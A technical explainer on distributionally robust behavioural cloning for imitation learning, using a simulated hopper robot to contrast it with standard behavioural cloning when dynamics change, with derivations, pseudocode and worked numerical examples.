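# Distributionally robust behavioural cloning: how it differs from standard behavioural cloning when the environment changes

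## Behavioural cloning and what changes when the environment does

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a controller, such as one for a robot or vehicle, from recordings of an expert performing a task. The recordings pair each state with the action the expert took in it, and supervised learning fits a policy that reproduces those actions. Training needs no reward signal and no further contact with the expert or the environment. Distributionally robust behavioural cloning (DRBC), which Panaganti, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning* (2023), uses the same recordings. BC minimises the average copying error over the recorded states, while DRBC minimises the worst average error that could arise if those states occurred in other proportions. The aim is a policy that still works where gravity, friction or motor strength differ from those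 of the recordings.

### A hopper as a decision process

A common test case is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Three hinges join its torso, thigh, leg and foot, and the task is to hop forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the controller receives eleven numbers at each step: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It outputs three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. A step lasts 0.008 seconds and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres, which usually means a fall, or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

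The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. The eleven numbers are the state s, and the three torques are the action a. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The transition kernel T(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s'. It captures all the physics of the hopper, including gravity, the friction under the foot, and the force a motor delivers for a given command. Changing any of these changes T, but s and a still stand for the same quantities. The process also has a distribution of starting states (the hopper begins at 1.25 metres with a tiny random disturbance), a reward, which BC does not use, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less.

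The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the measure for combinations of state, action and next state as d(s,a,s') = d(s) π(a|s) T(s'|s,a). The kernel T is the last factor in this product and also affects d(s), because where the hopper is now depends on how it moved before.

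BC looks at only one such measure. Write T° for the kernel of the nominal environment, the one behind the recordings, and d° for the expert's occupancy measure there. The imitation loss ℓ(s) is the distance between the learner's and the expert's action in state s, usually the squared error. BC then picks the policy that minimises

Σₛ d°(s) ℓ(s),

the average imitation loss over the expert's states in the nominal environment. In practice the program averages over N recorded pairs and gives each the weight 1/N, which drops the discount. A state that fills 2% of the recording therefore gets 2% of the weight, however costly a mistake in it would be. And nothing in the objective refers to any kernel but T°. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, point out that standard imitation methods take fixed dynamics for granted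 in this way.

### Why deployed states differ from recorded ones

The distribution of states in deployment can differ from d° because the learner's own errors lead it to different states, because the recordings cover the states unevenly, or because the dynamics have changed. All three are covariate shift, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Distribution shift caused by the learner's own errors has been studied the longest. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed that a cloned policy influences the states on which it must later act, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, over a task of H steps. One mistake can carry it into states that no demonstration contains, and in the worst case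 it errs at every step from then on. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives a bound of order H²ε expected mistakes, compared with Hε if mistakes did not affect later steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, the bound is 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.01 expected mistakes without these effects. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight because some problems do produce quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert to label the states it reaches and retrains on the enlarged data. Under suitable conditions, the expected number of mistakes then grows only linearly with H, but the expert has to stay available during training.

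Later theory distinguishes between discrete and continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are discrete, like moves in a board game, errors compound only mildly, at most polynomially in the horizon. They also report that training with the log-loss, which rewards high probability on the expert's action, can in some situations remove the dependence on horizon altogether. Such guarantees require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy with continuous actions will almost never do so, because even a learned torque of 0.4999 where the expert applied 0.5 counts as an error.

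The harsher results therefore apply to the hopper. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of problems in which any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy has an execution error over H steps of order 1.05^H times its training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control. Plain BC avoids this error growth if the expert stabilises the system and the recorded trajectories are sufficiently spread out.

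Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove growth of order 2^H for a different worst case, with smooth deterministic dynamics, in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*. Because older states contain less accumulated error, a policy that acts on an observation k steps old can reduce this to order (k+1)^(H/k), provided it still predicts the expert's action well. They also note that the growth is only quadratic when the commands set a robot's position directly.

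These are worst cases, and how robots behave between them has to be measured. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. For most states, the result was unclear. Where it was clear, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan after the disturbance rarely turned growth into clear decay. Goyal points out that BC trains a policy only on states the expert reached, so training does little to determine how the policy behaves after it drifts away from them.

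Uneven recording can skew the training data without any mistake by the learner. An operator may keep only the first two seconds of each hopper run, or discard every run with an untidy landing. The dataset then contains take-offs and landings in proportions that no continuous run would produce. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, by Seo, Lee and colleagues, addresses this case. According to the paper, the mismatch between learner and expert is already a weakness of BC, and expert data from an arbitrary state distribution make it more pronounced. The dynamics stay fixed. Better recording practice or more data of the missing kind would help.

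### When the dynamics themselves change

Dynamics shift is a difference between T° and the kernel in deployment. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a falling battery charge, a different floor surface and a heavier load as ordinary causes. For control systems, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes the shift that comes from the policy from shifts due to unfamiliar starting states, uncertain dynamics and random noise. More demonstrations from the nominal environment reduce the learner's errors, but they only give a more precise estimate of d°, which is no longer the right distribution.

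A simplified hopper with two states, upright and leaning, illustrates the effect. Under the expert's control in the nominal environment, an upright hopper begins to lean with probability 0.05 per step, and a leaning one recovers with probability 0.45. If it starts upright and γ = 0.99, it spends 9.8% of its discounted time leaning. With weaker motors, the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.40, and the same expert policy spends 19.6% of its discounted time leaning. Suppose a clone has an imitation loss of 0.01 when upright and 0.40 when leaning, which is plausible if leaning was rare in the recordings. Its average loss over the expert's states rises from 0.048 to 0.086, although its error in each state is unchanged.

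A perfect copy of the expert would meet the new state frequencies too. Its imitation loss would stay at zero, since it errs nowhere, but it might fall over all the same, because the expert's actions were right for the old dynamics. Suppose a lean angle x grows by 20% per step when nothing opposes it, and a torque u acts on it with motor strength m:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2 xₜ + m uₜ

The expert applies u = −0.5x. At full strength, m = 1, each step multiplies the lean by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. At m = 0.3, the same rule multiplies it by 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, so a lean of 0.01 radians passes the hopper's limit of 0.2 after 62 steps, or half a second. An expert who knew of the fault would push more than three times as hard, but recordings made at full strength don't include that response.

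The system in the example topples when left alone, but stable systems can have the same problem. Simchowitz and colleagues give two linear systems, each stable both on its own and under its own expert, in which neither expert stabilises the other system. Sometimes the new system cannot perform the required motion. Burnwal and colleagues note that a robot with a low speed limit cannot copy a fast one. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) conclude that even a modest shift in dynamics makes the guarantees of classical imitation learning vacuous, and unlimited data from the original environment cannot restore them where deployment leads to states absent from the recordings.

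### Distance between distributions, and an adversary

Any guarantee against changed dynamics has to say how large a change it covers. The measure used most here is the total variation (TV) distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

The two-state hopper spends 0.902 of its time upright and 0.098 leaning in the nominal environment, and 0.804 upright and 0.196 leaning with weak motors. Each share changes by 0.098, and the distance between the two distributions is half the sum of these changes, (0.098 + 0.098)/2 = 0.098. This is how much probability would have to move from upright to leaning to turn the first distribution into the second. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common.

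The same distance can be calculated for the kernel. From upright, the next-state probabilities change from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.90, 0.10), a distance of 0.05. From leaning, the distance is also 0.05. The long-run shares move by almost twice as much because the hopper starts to lean more often and takes longer to recover.

Distributionally robust optimisation uses such a distance to define a training objective. It fixes an ambiguity set, for instance all distributions within a chosen TV distance of the recorded one, and looks for the policy whose worst average loss over the set is smallest. This is usually described as a zero-sum game, an idea that *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) traces to John von Neumann. The learner picks a policy, and a fictitious adversary then picks the distribution from the set that makes the policy's average loss largest. The order of moves matters because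 the adversary can adapt its choice to the learner's but not the reverse, as the later survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains.

Suppose the learner can choose between two policies. Policy A is the clone described above, and policy B copies the expert less accurately when upright but more accurately when leaning. The adversary may move up to 0.098 of the probability.

| | Loss upright | Loss leaning | Average over recorded states | Worst average in the set |
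|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

BC chooses A, while the robust learner chooses B, giving up a little accuracy in the nominal environment to limit the loss if the environment changes. This trade-off arises only because neither policy matches the expert in both states. If the problem were realisable, meaning that the learner's policy class contained the expert's policy, then with enough data the learner could reach zero loss in both states, and the adversary could not increase the loss by shifting probability between them.

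For imitation under changed dynamics, the natural adversary picks a kernel. Agrawal and colleagues let it choose any T whose next-state distribution lies within a TV distance ρ' of the nominal one, separately for each state and action. With ρ' = 0.05 the set includes the hopper with weak motors. It can also include kernels that lead to next states impossible under the nominal one, a property of TV sets that *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) points out. The learner then minimises

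max over T of Σₛ dᵀ(s) ℓ(s),

where dᵀ is the expert's occupancy measure under the adversary's kernel T.

The formula still uses the states the expert would visit, so it leaves out the learner's own drift. The loss ℓ(s) also still compares the learner with the nominal expert, so the objective can prepare a policy for leaning more often but cannot train it to push harder when the motors are weak. Because every recording comes from T°, the learner cannot sample dᵀ for any other kernel. Panaganti and colleagues therefore let the adversary reweight the state distribution directly, within a set radius of the recorded one.

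## The 2023 algorithm: a robustness radius and a dual update

DRBC starts from the game over kernels described above, in which the adversary may pick any T within ρ' of the nominal kernel and the learner solves

minimise over π: max over T of Σₛ dᵀ(s) ℓ(s).

To train on nominal recordings alone, DRBC replaces the kernels with state distributions, which enlarges the ambiguity set, and then searches over a single number, λ, instead of over distributions. The derivation here follows two later papers, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026), which restate these steps and use DRBC as a baseline.

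Inside the maximum, the expert keeps its nominal policy whatever kernel T the adversary picks, so T affects how often each state occurs but not the loss ℓ(s) in that state. The sum is therefore linear in the state distribution, which the rest of the derivation depends on. If the objective used the learner's own state distribution instead, changing the learner's policy would also change the weights, and the problem would no longer be a reweighted regression.

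DRBC thus takes the expert's actions as correct and treats the dynamics as uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021), which shares its title with the 2025 paper on control systems, instead keeps the dynamics fixed and addresses demonstrations that are noisy or not consistently optimal. Its adversary picks behaviour that agrees with the statistics of the demonstrations, and the learner minimises its worst loss against such behaviour. For losses that add up over states and actions, the game becomes a convex problem, which avoids repeatedly solving a reinforcement learning problem. Bashiri and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and simulated highway driving. Their abbreviation, DRoIL, is easy to confuse with DROIL, which Agrawal and colleagues later used for "distributionally robust offline imitation learning", which does concern changed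 dynamics.

### From kernels to state distributions

How far can the expert's state distribution move if each next-state distribution moves by at most ρ'? Both restatements cite Lemma 7 of the 2023 paper for the answer:

TV(dᵀ, d°) ≤ γρ' / (1 − γ).

The proof takes a few lines. Let P(s'|s) be the probability that the expert's next state is s' when the current one is s, under kernel T, and let P° be the same under T°. For each s, P and P° differ by at most ρ', because each averages next-state distributions over the same expert actions. With μ as the distribution of starting states, every occupancy measure satisfies the balance equation

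d(s') = (1 − γ) μ(s') + γ Σₛ d(s) P(s'|s).

Subtract the equation for T° from the one for T. The starting states cancel, which leaves, in matrix notation,

dᵀ − d° = γ (dᵀ − d°) P + γ d° (P − P°).

Taking half the summed absolute value of each side gives D = TV(dᵀ, d°) on the left. On the right, the first term contributes at most γD, because passing two distributions through the same P cannot increase the total variation distance between them. The second term averages differences of at most ρ' and contributes at most γρ'. So D ≤ γD + γρ', and solving for D gives the lemma.

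With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. A TV distance never exceeds 1, so the lemma's bound is uninformative once ρ' exceeds 0.0101. For the two-state hopper with weak motors, ρ' was 0.05, so the bound was 4.95, while the actual shift was 0.098.

Part of this gap comes from the algebra. Imagine two hoppers that start in the same state under the same expert, one with kernel T° and the other with T, and let chance events match as often as the kernels allow. As long as the two hoppers are in the same state, they part with probability at most ρ' per step, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ρ')ᵗ. Adding this up with the discount gives a sharper bound,

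TV(dᵀ, d°) ≤ γρ' / (1 − γ + γρ'),

which stays below 1 and equals 0.83 at ρ' = 0.05. Some kernels reach it exactly. If every step carries an extra chance ρ' of a fall from which the hopper never gets up, and the nominal hopper never falls, the discounted time on the ground equals the bound. The two-state hopper stays far below it because it usually recovers from a lean within a few steps.

DRBC uses the simpler bound. It sets ρ = γρ'/(1 − γ) and lets the adversary choose any distribution q over states within TV distance ρ of the recorded one:

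minimise over π: max over q of Σₛ q(s) ℓ(s), subject to TV(q, d°) ≤ ρ.

This occupancy ball contains dᵀ for every admissible kernel, so a policy that does well in the ball's worst case does well under all of those kernels. But the ball also makes DRBC overly cautious. Agrawal and colleagues object in the 2025 paper that many distributions in the ball cannot arise from the expert's policy under any admissible kernel. For instance, the adversary could add landings without adding the take-offs that must precede them. DRBC may then give up accuracy in the nominal environment to guard against a mixture of states that no hopper could produce.

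The user sets ρ directly. In their DRBC runs, Agrawal and colleagues used 0.2 for the hopper and 0.6 for a four-legged robot called Ant. By the lemma, with γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.2 corresponds to ρ' = 0.002, and the sharper bound raises this only to 0.0025. The guarantee therefore covers only small changes to the kernel, even when ρ looks large. Specific changes can be much larger and still fall inside the ball. The weak motors, for example, have ρ' = 0.05 but shift the two-state hopper by less than 0.2.

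### Replacing the adversary with a threshold

The ball still contains infinitely many distributions. For a fixed policy, let M be the largest loss in any state, and write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The worst average loss over the ball then equals

min over λ of { Σₛ d°(s) (ℓ(s) − λ)₊ + ρ (M − λ)₊ + λ }.

Only the recorded distribution d° appears in this formula, which is called the dual of the adversary's problem.

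To see that the worst case cannot exceed the formula, take any λ and any q in the ball. Since ℓ is at most λ + (ℓ − λ)₊,

Σ q ℓ ≤ λ + Σ q (ℓ − λ)₊.

Replacing q by d° on the right changes the sum by at most ρ(M − λ)₊. The function (ℓ − λ)₊ lies between 0 and (M − λ)₊, and q differs from d° by moving at most ρ of the probability, so each unit of moved probability can gain at most (M − λ)₊. Hence

Σ q ℓ ≤ λ + Σ d° (ℓ − λ)₊ + ρ (M − λ)₊.

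This holds for every λ, so it also holds for the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

One distribution turns both inequalities into equalities. Remove a share ρ of the probability from d°, starting with the states of lowest loss and working upwards, and put all of it on the state with loss M. Let λ be the loss at which the removal stops. No probability remains on states with losses below λ, so the first inequality is an equality. All the moved probability came from states where (ℓ − λ)₊ was zero and went to the state where it is M − λ, so the second is an equality too. (If no single state attains the largest loss, the adversary can get as close to it as it likes.)

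The construction also gives the best λ. Below M, the formula's value changes with λ at a rate of Pr(ℓ ≤ λ) − ρ, where the probability is under d°. This rate is negative while less than a share ρ of the states have losses up to λ, and positive once more than that share do, so the minimum is at the ρ-quantile of the losses. With ρ = 0.2, λ separates the 20% of recorded states where the learner copies best from the other 80%. The adversary moves the probability of the best-copied 20% to the single worst state.

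The appendix of the 2026 paper by Agrawal and colleagues mistakenly has a minimum over distributions where this equation has a maximum. The dual formula is at least the ordinary average loss, because λ + (ℓ − λ)₊ is never less than ℓ, and the smallest average in the ball is at most the ordinary average loss, so the two can be equal only in trivial cases. The main text has the maximum, and the training loss is correct. The slip probably comes from the lemma the appendix cites, which is from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022). That paper deals with rewards, where the worst case is the lowest value, so a minimum is right there, but the signs have to be reversed for a loss.

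The 2022 proof starts from a general formula for a family of distances between distributions. The formula has two unknowns, a threshold λ and a penalty per unit of distance. For total variation (TV), the formula is infinite unless the penalty is at least the gap between the largest loss M and the threshold. Setting the penalty to that gap leaves λ as the only unknown and produces the term ρ(M − λ)₊.

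In that earlier setting, the adversary changed the next-state distribution separately for each state-action pair, so the method had to learn a function that gives a threshold for each pair. DRBC reweights only one distribution, so its threshold is a single number. The earlier method also needed the lowest value over all states, which Panaganti and colleagues call infeasible to compute with function approximation. They avoided computing it by assuming a fail-state, which fixes that value in advance. DRBC can't fix its worst case in advance, because the state in which the learner copies the expert worst changes as the policy changes.

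### Conditional value at risk

Rearranging the dual connects it to a measure from finance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the highest-loss share 1 − ρ, the usual formula is

CVaR = min over λ of { λ + Σ d° (ℓ − λ)₊ / (1 − ρ) }.

Since the best λ never exceeds M, the dual of DRBC can be written as

(1 − ρ) · CVaR + ρ · M.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, take this identity from the 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and explain it by separating the two changes that a TV ball lets the adversary make at once. If the adversary can only delete a share ρ of the low-loss probability and rescale the rest, the result is CVaR. If it can only mix in a share ρ of arbitrary new probability, the result is (1 − ρ) times the ordinary average loss plus ρ times the maximum loss.

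The CVaR part of the loss averages over many states. At ρ = 0.2, it covers the worse-copied 80%. The maximum depends on a single state, which receives the full weight ρ, so a faulty recording, such as a dropped motor command, can dominate training if it produces the largest loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the worst case is infinite if the loss has no upper limit. The hopper's loss is at most 12 as long as the policy's torques, like the expert's, stay between −1 and 1, because each of the three squared errors is then at most 4.

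The formula simplifies further when the radius ρ is no larger than the probability of the state with the lowest loss. The adversary then only needs to take probability from that state, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary average plus ρ times the gap between the largest and smallest losses. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) treats this rate of increase as a measure of how widely the losses spread. Training with a small radius is therefore ordinary cloning with a penalty on uneven copying. Copying the easy states worse would narrow the gap but would not reduce the worst-case loss, because no state's weight can be negative.

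### The training loop

Each training step alternates between the adversary and the learner. The program finds the best λ for the current policy, then improves the policy with λ held fixed. The table gives pseudocode for both methods, for a minibatch (a small random sample of the recording) of b pairs.

| Line | BC | DRBC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | repeat: | repeat: |
| 2 | draw b recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) | draw b recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) |
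| 3 | ℓᵢ ← squared distance between π(sᵢ) and aᵢ | ℓᵢ ← squared distance between π(sᵢ) and aᵢ |
| 4 | | M ← largest ℓᵢ |
| 5 | | λ ← value in [0, M] that minimises the loss J in line 6 |
| 6 | J ← (1/b) Σ ℓᵢ | J ← (1/b) Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊ + ρ (M − λ)₊ + λ |
| 7 | take a gradient step on π to reduce J | take a gradient step on π to reduce J, with λ fixed |

Line 5 is the dual update. The search can stay between 0 and M because J decreases with λ below 0 and increases with λ above M. Agrawal and colleagues prove this in the 2026 paper, then search a slightly wider interval, up to (1 + ρ) times the largest loss, which still contains the minimum. J is convex in λ, so any one-dimensional search finds the minimum. Sorting the losses also works, because J is minimised at the loss whose rank from the bottom is ρb, rounded up to a whole number. For a few hundred numbers, the extra computation is negligible.

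In the gradient in line 7, pairs with losses below λ contribute nothing, pairs above λ keep their usual weight of 1/b, and the worst pair gets 1/b + ρ. (The pair exactly at λ should keep a fraction of its weight. The step with fixed λ drops that fraction, which amounts to less than 1/b.) Agrawal and colleagues train DRBC for two million steps with b = 256. At the hopper's radius of 0.2, the gradient ignores the 51 pairs with the lowest losses in each minibatch and weights the worst pair about 52 times as much as an ordinary one. At Ant's radius of 0.6, the worst pair carries 60% of the total weight.

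Setting ρ = 0 recovers BC. The middle term of J disappears, and λ = 0 is a minimiser. Since squared errors are never negative, (ℓᵢ − 0)₊ equals ℓᵢ, and J becomes the average loss in the left column. Agrawal and colleagues compare the two methods in this way, giving BC the same network and optimiser as DRBC but no dual updates or uncertainty term. Setting ρ = 1 lets the adversary move all the probability to the worst state, and J becomes M.

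The dual update is exact for the current policy, but the policy step has no such guarantee. If the policy is linear in its parameters and the loss is the squared error, the worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex. Gradient methods with suitable step sizes then reach the minimax policy if they use the full recording. If the policy is a neural network, training may settle on a suboptimal policy, as it may in ordinary BC.

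### Which states the maximum includes

Line 4 of the table takes the maximum over the minibatch, whereas the derivation takes it over all states. There is also an intermediate option, and what the adversary can do depends on which of the three is used.

The kernel guarantee must account for all states, because a changed kernel can lead the expert into states that never occur in the nominal environment. The program cannot compute the loss in those states because the expert's actions there are unknown. It could substitute a fixed upper limit, such as 12 for the hopper, but a constant has zero gradient, so the maximum would stop influencing the policy and training would reduce to minimising CVaR. The certified loss would also be very high, at least 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for ρ = 0.2, even if the policy copied the expert perfectly.

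The 2026 paper by Agrawal and colleagues defines the maximum over states that have positive probability under d°, which in practice are the recorded states. The adversary can then only change the proportions of recorded states, so the guarantee no longer covers kernels that produce new ones. Even for the nominal distribution, a finite recording can miss the worst state. For a fixed policy and 2,000 independent samples, the states with losses above the largest recorded one have a total probability of at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. States that rare would barely change an average loss, but the adversary can move its whole share ρ to one of them. The bound is also optimistic for a trained policy, because consecutive steps of a run are not independent and training has already reduced the losses on the recorded states.

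Using the whole recording would mean evaluating every pair at each step, 2,000 for the hopper and 8,000 for Ant in these tests. A minibatch takes less computation, and Agrawal and colleagues use one in the published algorithm for their own method, which applies the same loss to a pretrained model. But it weakens the adversary further, because a minibatch of 256 pairs contains the worst pair in the hopper recording only 12.8% of the time, and the worst in Ant's only 3.2% of the time. On average, the worst pair in the minibatch ranks about eighth worst in the hopper recording and 31st in Ant's. The extra weight ρ therefore moves among a group of badly copied pairs during training, which makes the method less sensitive to a single faulty pair.

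The robust loss also comes out too low on average when computed on a minibatch, because the minibatch maximum can't exceed the maximum over the full recording and because λ adapts to the particular sample. BC doesn't have this bias, since its average loss on a random minibatch equals, in expectation, the average over the full recording. Anyone reporting a worst-case loss after training should compute it once on the full recording or, better, on demonstrations the policy hasn't seen.

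Chen and colleagues offer another compromise for problems where the loss has no upper bound. They use part of the data to find a region that contains most of the probability, let the adversary add probability only inside that region, and separately bound the contribution from outside it. The maximum then covers unrecorded points in the region but remains finite. They tested this on inventory control, house prices and text classification. In imitation, not knowing the expert's actions at the unrecorded points would still be an obstacle.

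### What a low robust loss guarantees

Let W(π) be the robust loss of a policy, with the maximum over all states and ρ = γρ'/(1 − γ). Combining the lemma with the dual gives, for every kernel T within ρ' of the nominal one,

Σₛ dᵀ(s) ℓ(s) ≤ W(π).

In any of these environments, the learner's average copying error on the states the expert would visit is at most W(π). Computing this bound doesn't require knowing T or sampling from it. BC gives no comparable guarantee for changed dynamics, although one can compute W for a BC-trained policy and get the same guarantee, usually with a larger bound.

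A copying error is not yet a fall or a lost reward. A standard identity in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes the connection. Let J_T be the total discounted reward of a policy under T. For deterministic policies, the identity expresses the reward gap between expert and learner through the states the expert visits: in each one, it compares taking the expert's action with taking the learner's, when the learner controls every later step. Suppose this choice changes the total reward by at most K per unit of distance between the two actions. Then, with ℓ as the squared distance,

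J_T(expert) − J_T(π) ≤ K √W(π) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a robust loss of 0.0001, the gap is at most K. The objective ignores the learner's own drift but can still bound its performance because K includes the effects of drift. If one wrong torque soon topples the hopper, K is large and the bound is of little use, and DRBC does not directly reduce K. In the worst cases that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, where small errors grow exponentially, K would have to grow exponentially too.

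The bound also covers only the reward gap between the learner and the nominal expert. At 30% motor strength, the controller from the lean-angle example topples, and a perfect copy of it topples too, even though the reward gap is zero.

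## A worked example: when the robust loss changes the policy and when it does not

With only a few states, we can work out the robust loss by hand. Suppose the expert visits five states equally often, and a clone's imitation losses in them are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The BC loss is their mean, 0.36. With a radius of ρ = 0.2, the adversary may move a fifth of the probability, which is one state's share. It moves this share from the state with zero loss to the state with the highest loss, doubling that state's probability.

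| Loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

The dual gives the same number without moving any probability. With the threshold λ at 0.1, the losses exceed it by 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, which averages 0.28. Adding ρ(M − λ) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and then λ gives 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.56. Any λ from 0 to 0.1 gives the same result; at λ = 0, for example, the sum is 0.36 + 0.2 + 0. Outside that range the formula gives a larger value, such as 0.58 at λ = 0.2 and 0.70 at λ = 0.5.

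Doubling the radius to ρ = 0.4 raises the worst case to 0.74. This adds less than the first 0.2 did, because the next fifth of the probability comes from a state that already had a loss of 0.1. The worst case is 0.90 at ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 0.8, all the probability is on the worst state, so the worst case is 1 and a larger radius doesn't change it.

### One action for two states

These numbers rate a fixed policy. To see how the robust loss affects the choice of policy, take an expert who plays 0 in a common state, which fills 90% of the recording, and 1 in a rare state, which fills the other 10%. The learner can't tell the states apart and can output only one number θ. Its squared loss is θ² in the common state and (1 − θ)² in the rare one. If the rare state makes up a share p of all states, the average loss is

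(1 − p) θ² + p (1 − θ)² = (θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so the best output is θ = p. For BC, p is the recorded share, 0.1, so BC outputs 0.1. For DRBC at ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves a probability of 0.2 to the rare state, where the loss is larger as long as θ is below 0.5. This raises p to 0.3, so DRBC outputs 0.3.

| Share of the rare state in deployment | Loss of BC (θ = 0.1) | Loss of DRBC (θ = 0.3) |
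|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10% (as recorded) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The break-even share of 20% lies midway between the two outputs because only the distance between θ and p matters. For radii up to 0.4, DRBC outputs 0.1 + ρ and breaks even at a share of 0.1 + ρ/2. In this example, it does better than BC only if the rare state's share rises by more than half of what the radius allows. If the rare state becomes rarer, DRBC does worse than BC by even more than it does on the recorded distribution.

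When ρ is 0.4 or higher, DRBC outputs 0.5. Both losses are then 0.25, and the recorded frequencies no longer matter. Seo and colleagues consider an adversary that can pick any state distribution, which corresponds to ρ = 1, and call the resulting objective overly pessimistic.

The training loop given earlier is likely to give 0.5 for this example at ρ = 0.2 as well, which is wrong. Nine tenths of the pairs have exactly the same loss, and λ equals that loss. With λ fixed, and with the usual convention that (x)₊ has zero slope at x = 0, these pairs contribute nothing to the gradient, although the adversary leaves them 0.7 of the probability. Only the rare state then changes θ, until the two losses are equal. Recordings of continuous motion seldom contain exact ties, but where they occur, the program should weight the pairs by the adversary's probabilities, here 0.7 for the common state and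 0.3 for the rare one.

### A separate action for each state

If the learner can choose a separate action for each state, BC outputs 0 in the common state and 1 in the rare one, with zero loss in both. DRBC learns the same policy at every radius, including ρ = 1.

The same holds for any realisable problem with enough data. If the average loss is zero, the loss is zero in every recorded state, so the adversary cannot raise it by moving probability between states. Conversely, a policy with zero robust loss also has zero average loss, so the two objectives have the same minimisers. When the fit is close but imperfect, the two losses are still nearly equal, because moving a share ρ of the probability adds at most ρM, where M is the largest recorded loss. With M = 0.001 and ρ = 0.2, the difference is at most 0.0002.

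However, leftover error alone doesn't make the policies differ. Suppose a motor limit caps the learner's action at 0.8. With a separate action for each state, both methods choose 0 in the common state and 0.8 in the rare one. A loss of 0.04 remains in the rare state, so the average loss is 0.004 and the robust loss is 0.012. Changing the action in the common state would not reduce either loss. DRBC changes the policy only if the learner can reduce the loss in one state by accepting more in another, as it could with the shared θ.

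Even then, DRBC may protect against a shift that changes in the environment cannot cause. Suppose there is a single state in which an inconsistent expert plays 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. The recorded pairs have the same losses as in the two-state example, so BC outputs 0.1 and DRBC, which in practice computes its loss pair by pair, outputs 0.3. But no change in gravity or friction would make this expert play 1 more often in that state, so moving from 0.1 to 0.3 gives no protection against such changes.

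Suppose the example also had a third state, absent from the data, in which the expert would play −1. That state would have zero weight in BC's average, and also in DRBC's objective when the maximum covers only recorded states, as Agrawal and colleagues define it. A learner with a separate action for each state would keep its initial action there. If that action were 0, its loss in the third state would be 1, and spending 30% of deployment there would add 0.3 to the average loss of both methods. Goel and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind.

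### Shared parameters

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on recorded states also changes its actions in other states. Many policies can match the expert on every recorded state and still differ on the others. The two methods may find different policies among these even though their losses have the same minimisers, and DRBC's weights might in principle lead to a better one.

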